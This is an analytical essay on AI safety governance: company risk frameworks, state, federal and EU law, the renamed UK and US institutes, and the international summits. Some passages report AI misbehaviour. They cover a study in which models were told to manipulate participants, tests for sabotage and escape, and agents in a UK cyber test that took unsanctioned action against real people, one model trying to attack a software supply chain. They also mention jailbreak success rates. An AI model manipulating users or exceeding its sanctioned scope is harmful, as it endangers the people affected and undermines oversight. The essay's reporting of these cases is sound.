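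In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study of manipulation by AI models. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a conversation with a model or to a comparison group without AI. In some conversations, the model had explicit instructions to manipulate the participant. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The study distinguishes between whether manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model tries it (propensity).

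Google still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. It recommends the same level of security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Under its fifth criterion, OpenAI treats slow harm as a reason to leave a risk off its list.

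Measurability was one of OpenAI's five criteria, and an experiment like Google DeepMind's suggests that persuasion can be measured. Severity is harder to establish. OpenAI's argument on that point still holds, because a changed attitude in a study does not show that persuasion could cause mass casualties.

The harm a persuasive model could do also depends on how someone used it. The maker of a popular assistant could have it covertly argue against users' opinions on a certain policy. A campaign could argue openly with millions of people, if it could get them to talk to its chatbot. In a real election, other campaigns would push back, so the effect of one conversation in an experiment is a poor guide to the effect on a vote.

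This uncertainty favours Google's approach of testing for the capability and keeping the threshold exploratory. It gives little support for holding back a model just because it is persuasive.

### Risks without an owner

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The document covers influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI describes its approach to them as exploratory. OpenAI did not change the voluntary list of risks in its Preparedness Framework, which it said "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

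Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) opens with this sequence as an example. Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The documents are dated and archived, so he could track what each company added or dropped. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

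Acute risks that a company can quantify, such as help with weapons, appear in both voluntary frameworks and legally required disclosures. Harmful manipulation appears in the required disclosures but is missing from most of the voluntary frameworks. Maynard attributes the pattern to four filters: whether a company can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit the response, and how much acting on the risk would disadvantage the company against competitors. He calls a risk that fails these filters an "orphan". He recommends defining risk more broadly, as a threat to anything people value, so that companies would notice harms much less severe than a catastrophe.

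Maynard finds little evidence that the danger from manipulation suddenly rose between April 2025 and May 2026, which suggests that legal pressure brought manipulation back onto the list of risks. Google DeepMind's case complicates this account because the company added manipulation to a voluntary framework. But Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, so regulators may have influenced its list too.

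A company could reply that it handles the risks missing from its framework elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, assigns other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company could also argue that a short list lets it reserve its most demanding work for the worst dangers. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the analysis of misaligned models alone fills more than 60 pages, and few companies would write that much about every harm their products might cause.

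That is a reasonable defence of a short list, but it does not address Maynard's complaint about disclosure. He writes that OpenAI did real work on persuasion after April 2025, but without published thresholds, responses fixed in advance or a public record of how the company's thinking changed. A company could publish test results for manipulation without promising to stop development over them.

Maynard produced an earlier draft with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which is one of the four companies he studies. He then spent three days rewriting it himself. Readers can check his account of the changes against the companies' dated documents.

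Which risks should pass the severity filter is also open to dispute. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the specialists placed sophisticated false information and the centralisation of power among the five most severe. They estimated that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

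With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10%. TechTarget lists them as dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. False information is not among them, which somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion by ordinary means. But none of the three companies has a separate threshold for unemployment, environmental harm or concentrated power, although Anthropic mentions the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research. The percentages are judgements rather than measurements, and people who specialise in AI risk probably worry about it more than other experts do.

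### A nonprofit grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, has published its own assessments of AI companies since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

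| Company | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
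| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a broader range of issues than the companies' own frameworks. Nine of its 37 indicators concern current harms, and only four concern existential safety. These counts do not determine the grades, because the experts grade whole domains and weight the evidence as they see fit. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much one strict grader lowers a score.

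Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so it would lose first place only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, where OpenAI is ahead. The middle of the table is less stable. On current harms alone, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtake Meta. The grades also depend on whether existential safety counts. A plain average of Anthropic's six domain grades is about 2.55, a C+, and without existential safety it rises to 2.8, a B-. None of the domains covers unemployment.

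The institute has a stake in some of what it grades. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One grader, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and another, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI rules. The index criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, and advises Anthropic to reverse its change. Anthropic's policy confirms the change. Whether it deserves a lower grade depends on whether a pause by one company would reduce the total risk, and the institute's graders and Anthropic disagree about that.

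The grades also combine technical tests with assessments of governance and transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

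## Which harms count in law: California, New York, Illinois, Brussels and Congress

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they choose, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have, but legislators must vote to change a statute. When they write one, they must decide how much harm is enough to count. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for AI at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

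The table compares their laws with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The figure 10²⁶ refers to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Bill or law | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Causes covered | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million (not for weapons) | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable gravity | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations that cost over $100 million to train, and of costly modifications to them |
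| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
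| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version changed the threshold and adopted most of California's wording. Illinois then modelled its law on California's and New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

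SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not cover a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm herself, because only one person is harmed and encouraging self-harm is not a listed cause. A chatbot that harmed 60 teenagers over a year would probably not be covered either, because the injuries must come from a single incident. The act also excludes discrimination and job losses, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Fraud can qualify only if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion.

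The definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap for cyberattacks. It covers an attack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't cover one that a person directs while the model only supplies expertise, because the clause on expert help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

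The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies have to write about, but the law does not make causing a catastrophe an offence in itself. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could therefore be fined for ignoring its framework even if nobody was hurt, but avoid a fine under this law after a disaster if it had followed a weak framework. Victims could still sue under other laws.

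Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in January 2028.

### What each side wanted from SB 1047

SB 1047 would have gone further, requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help draft and promote a bill, were three nonprofits: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the centre behind the 2023 extinction statement; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power; and the youth organisation Encode.

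Critics pointed out financial interests on both sides. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained from an audit requirement. He gave up his stake in July 2024. On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, including World Labs, which was founded by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who became the bill's best-known academic opponent.

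| Who | What they asked for | What the text of August 2024 contained |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit sponsors | A duty to prevent catastrophe, and a state agency to oversee it | The duty stayed in weaker form; the agency went |
| Anthropic | No new agency; penalties mainly after harm occurs; credit for a good safety plan | Most of this, though cloud providers still had to check who their large customers were |
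| OpenAI | Federal rules in place of state ones | Nothing |
| Meta | No liability for what others do with freely released models | Responsibility passed to anyone who spent over $10 million on modifying a model |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on harmful uses of AI, and none on building models | Nothing |
| Li and other academics | Protection for open models and university research | The same $10 million rule as for Meta |

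Anthropic got the most because it asked for specific changes and made its support conditional on them. In July 2024 it objected that a new agency might write detailed safety rules before anyone knew which ones worked. It preferred to let companies experiment and punish those whose carelessness led to disaster. Wiener's amendments removed the agency and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said he was not certain.

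OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should handle risks of this kind, so no amendment to a state bill could have given the company what it wanted. He also argued that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted, and that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

Li objected to the bill's effect on openly released models, whose weights anyone can download. University researchers depend on these models because they can't afford to train their own. She argued that Meta might stop releasing them if it could be liable for a stranger's misuse. The $10 million rule only partly addressed this concern, because the original developer stayed responsible for cheaper modifications, which can include removing a model's safeguards. Other academics, including Geoffrey Hinton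 and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The second objection would point towards a law that covers present-day harms as well as catastrophes.

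Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a report on frontier AI, and legislators drew on it for California's next law, SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis for members, lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors again for SB 53, with the Secure AI Project in place of the Center for AI Safety's fund.

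SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised but narrowed the scope of its main duties by adding a revenue threshold. The California Legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to a tenth of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Changes to what companies had to do made a frontier law acceptable to Newsom, while his argument about which harms and models to cover had little visible effect.

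### OpenAI changes its position in Illinois

In early 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The bill appears to be SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February.

SB 3444 defines "critical harm" much as the original RAISE Act did: at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons or a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. But it uses this threshold to limit developers' liability. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol, would not be liable for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection would not cover harm below the threshold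 so, read literally, the bill would let families sue such a developer if its negligence killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

The bill's shield is a large reward for publishing a safety plan, since the bill sets no minimum quality for the plan and requires no outside audit. A developer with a similar plan would also count as compliant if it accepted the EU's safety requirements for AI models or let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had proposed both routes to Newsom in August 2025 as ways for companies to satisfy California's rules. A defender of the bill could reply that no company can insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster that a stranger causes with its product, and that the shield gives companies a reason to publish safety plans.

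OpenAI employees said they were disappointed that the company supported the liability bill. One told Transformer that colleagues had also complained to OpenAI's global affairs team about its policy actions and its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI laws. At a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, who leads the team, employees pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it. In the same weeks, it withdrew its support for the liability bill and endorsed SB 315.

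This sequence suggests that the employees mattered, but OpenAI had another reason to switch. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators modelled SB 315 on the laws in California and New York at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a de facto national standard. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law, so a nearly identical law in a third state would add little burden. It would also make Congress more likely to use the shared text as a model. Lehane called this "reverse federalism".

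The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had opposed both this bill and RAISE. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported state laws on catastrophic risk, but Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest investors in AI start-ups, did not. Direct costs to small companies don't easily explain the firm's opposition, because the revenue threshold puts the main duties on big developers. The firm may fear that states will lower the threshold later.

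### Brussels includes manipulation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part.

Every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess four risks for each such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European list sets no threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The law presumes that a model needs this scrutiny once its training exceeds 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

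California's definition does not include manipulation, so the European code is more likely the legal reason OpenAI covered influence operations in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion from its voluntary list.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, also had large-scale discrimination on its main list. By the third draft, in March 2025, the authors had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies could consider if they wished. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this rewrote a law they had agreed on. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected the public's access to reliable information.

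The final text restored some of what the third draft had removed. Signatories looking for systemic risks beyond the four must consider threats to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole, but they have to fully assess only the risks they identify as systemic. A developer could consider discrimination, conclude that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind, and do no further assessment.

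Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the Commission had given AI developers privileged access through separate workshops, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. Many companies were unhappy too. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Google signed but warned that the code might slow Europe's development of AI, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The drafters had good reason to consult the people who run the tests the code requires. Still, the harms that companies already had procedures for went on the compulsory list, with manipulation as the main exception, while the harms that civil society groups pressed for were mostly left to the companies' judgement.

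### The fight over preemption

Congress could replace all three state laws through preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have withheld federal money from states that enforced such rules (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

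President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required safety plans from large developers and child protection plans for popular chatbots. It had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

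In March the administration sent Congress an outline for a law that would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", however, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under this distinction between building AI and using it, states could still regulate many present-day harms but not catastrophic risk, because their laws on catastrophic risk apply to developers.

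On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would face federal duties on catastrophic risk and regular audits by licensed outside organisations. The draft used the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion but left out the condition that the harm come from a single incident.

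Labour unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, a critique of the safety groups' tactics, Leicht objects that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to school shootings. He thinks the groups were tied to a broad alliance, including unions and child safety campaigners, whose members would never give up state powers in exchange for rules that covered only catastrophes. That alliance had helped to defeat the moratorium. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that waiting for a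 better offer was a reasonable bet.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten version of the safety part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). From the safety groups' point of view, it was a better offer. The bill restores the single-incident condition but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of causes, which would cover a model that advises a human hacker. It also changes which companies count as large. Illinois counts developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act counts those that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded company with few customers could be exempt from the main Illinois duties but still subject to the federal ones.

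The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. None of the three state laws goes that far. For the very largest developers, licensed organisations would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would make the loss of a useful product part of a legal test of safety, although both main definitions of AI safety exclude it. An assessor would have to weigh a small chance of mass death against, say, faster drug discovery, and the bill doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk.

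Its preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. States could not place new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Those obligations are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all three of which the summary names as targets. Laws on the use of AI, laws that protect minors and general consumer law would survive.

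*What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements of the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation praised it as light-touch. The office chose supporters, but some of them still wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

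Congress has not passed a preemption law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the lawmakers who wrote the June draft split the rest of it into 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. In November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

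The best argument for preemption is that state rules can conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, cites laws that require a service to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. A company can't resolve such a conflict by spending more on compliance, and small firms may leave the state. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, which is why even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave them to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

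The association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker support. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The state laws on catastrophic risk also don't conflict much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect already created a national standard.

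Opponents can point out that the state laws exist and the federal one does not. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that federal law could provide consistency without removing them. A freeze is also risky when the technology moves quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, notes that nothing in the July text ties preemption to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the ban on state rules could remain with no federal duties to replace them. The essay argues that one added sentence would fix this.

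Trahan's revised outline meets Butler's main demand, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Illinois is stricter on reporting critical incidents, giving developers 72 hours, while the June draft of the federal law would have given them 15 days in most cases. But the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a dangerous model, which the Illinois law does not. The Illinois deadline would probably survive if judges compared the laws clause by clause, but it might not if they compared them as a whole.

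## From safety to security: the renamed government institutes and the summits

While Congress and the states argued over who may regulate AI developers, the British and American governments were already testing the developers' models. Each government announced an AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and no summit after Bletchley has had the word in its title.

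The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute's first task was to test powerful new models before release. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also promised technical tools for regulators, such as a way to check training data for bias. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that by February 2024 the tests covered misuse, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. The institute could not make rules or block a release.

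The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, and companies submitted models to it voluntarily. In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### The new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

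Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", which was not quite accurate, since the 2023 launch had promised tools to detect bias. The government also used the renaming to announce a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Although a separate government unit negotiated the deal, it made Britain a partner of a company whose models the institute tests.

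Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the renamed American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but most of the centre's new tasks concern national security. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", wording that officials can use to set aside risks they consider speculative.

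Lutnick also assigned the centre work that neither main definition of AI safety includes. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track international competition, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Bias is missing from the list, though Lutnick did not exclude it by name as Kyle had.

### What the institutes did next

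| Subject | UK announcement, 2025 | UK work since | US announcement, 2025 | US work since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Tests of safeguards on biological models | Named | A chemistry benchmark |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Tests of American and Chinese models | Named | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| Models that escape control | Not named | Tests for sabotage and escape | Not named | Guidance on incidents during training |
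| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Named | Research on both | Not named | None announced |
| Bias | Excluded | No blog post by title | Not named | Left to a wider NIST consortium |
| Political persuasion | Not named | Experiments on persuasion and voters | Foreign influence only | Tests for Communist Party narratives |
| Rival countries' models | Not named | Several cyber tests | Named | Tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |

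The blog of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that its work has not narrowed as some observers expected when it was renamed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* suggested that "security" would exclude misinformation from chatbots and effects on society, which "safety" had covered. Since the renaming, the institute has published research on whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI models persuade people, and how much they raise productivity at work. None of its post titles mentions bias or discrimination, but none did in the year before the change either, so the government apparently excluded a subject on which the institute had published little.

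AISI also continued to work on loss of control. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The grants came from a joint fund that had reached £27 million. Later that year, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to attack a software supply chain.

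In the United States, the larger change was in what the public could read. CAISI's most prominent public assessments were of Chinese models. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do.

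One of these compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives, a test for political bias, which had otherwise dropped out of the centre's mandate. Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates".

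The security results are useful to any business choosing a model, however Lutnick interpreted them. The claim about price is weaker because it is based on only one American model, which cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI has also published findings that do not favor American companies. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the Chinese model was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released, and that it performed about as well as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

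NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 outside organisations, also lost "safety" from its name in 2026, but one of its six task groups still studies "bias and limitations of generative tools", as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. However, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's general guide to AI risks, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025).

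Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, describes the US renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie describes the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support. President Trump had already repealed Biden's order on AI, so the institute might well have closed.

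Carvao's interpretation fits the American mandate better than the British one. An office that defends companies against foreign regulation has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and Britain gave its institute no such job. But the new American mandate may also have helped CAISI survive, by giving an administration hostile to "safety" its own reasons to keep the testers.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

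While the institutes shifted their focus towards weapons and crime, the international summits took on jobs, access to technology and economic development.

| Summit | Title | Who took part | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | About 100 invited officials, company heads, researchers and campaigners | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
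| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | A small group of leaders online; ministers and companies in person | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI: ten countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, including China and India but not the US or UK |
| Delhi, February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Governments, companies and campaigners, with an exhibition for the public | New Delhi declaration: more than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |

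The Bletchley Declaration mentioned bias and privacy but focused mostly on the strongest models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Participants also agreed to invest in public testing and to share results with other countries where relevant, according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

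The title of the Seoul summit's declaration added innovation and inclusion to safety. The companies also promised there to write safety frameworks, which was probably the summit series' most concrete result on catastrophic risk. The Paris summit, co-chaired by India, then put the unions' concerns on the official agenda by including the future of work and AI in the public interest among its main themes.

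The Paris statement called for AI that is open, sustainable and accessible to poorer countries, and it warned against concentrated markets. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Kyle renamed the British institute three days later.

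The Delhi summit was the first of the four held in a developing country. India divided the programme into seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. The others included skills, science and wider access to computing power. AI companies again made voluntary promises, but these were to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Countries that mostly buy AI rather than build it had gained influence over the agenda, and they have good reason to care whether a model works in Hindi or Swahili.

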